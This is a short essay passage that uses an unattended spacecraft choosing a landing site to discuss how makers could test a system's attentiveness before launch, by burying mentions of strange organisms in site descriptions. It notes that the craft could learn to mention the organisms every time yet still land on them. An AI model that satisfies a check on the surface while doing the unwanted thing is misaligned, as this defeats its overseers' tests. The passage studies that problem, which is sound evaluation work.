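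But an attentive craft could consider the organisms carefully and still use either site. Knutsson and Munthe expect a person who becomes more attentive to behave differently over time, though they can't predict exactly how. The makers of an unattended craft would need to know before launch how it would behave. They could bury mentions of strange organisms in long descriptions of landing sites and check whether the craft brought them up. They would also have to check where it landed, because it could learn to mention the organisms every time and still land on them.
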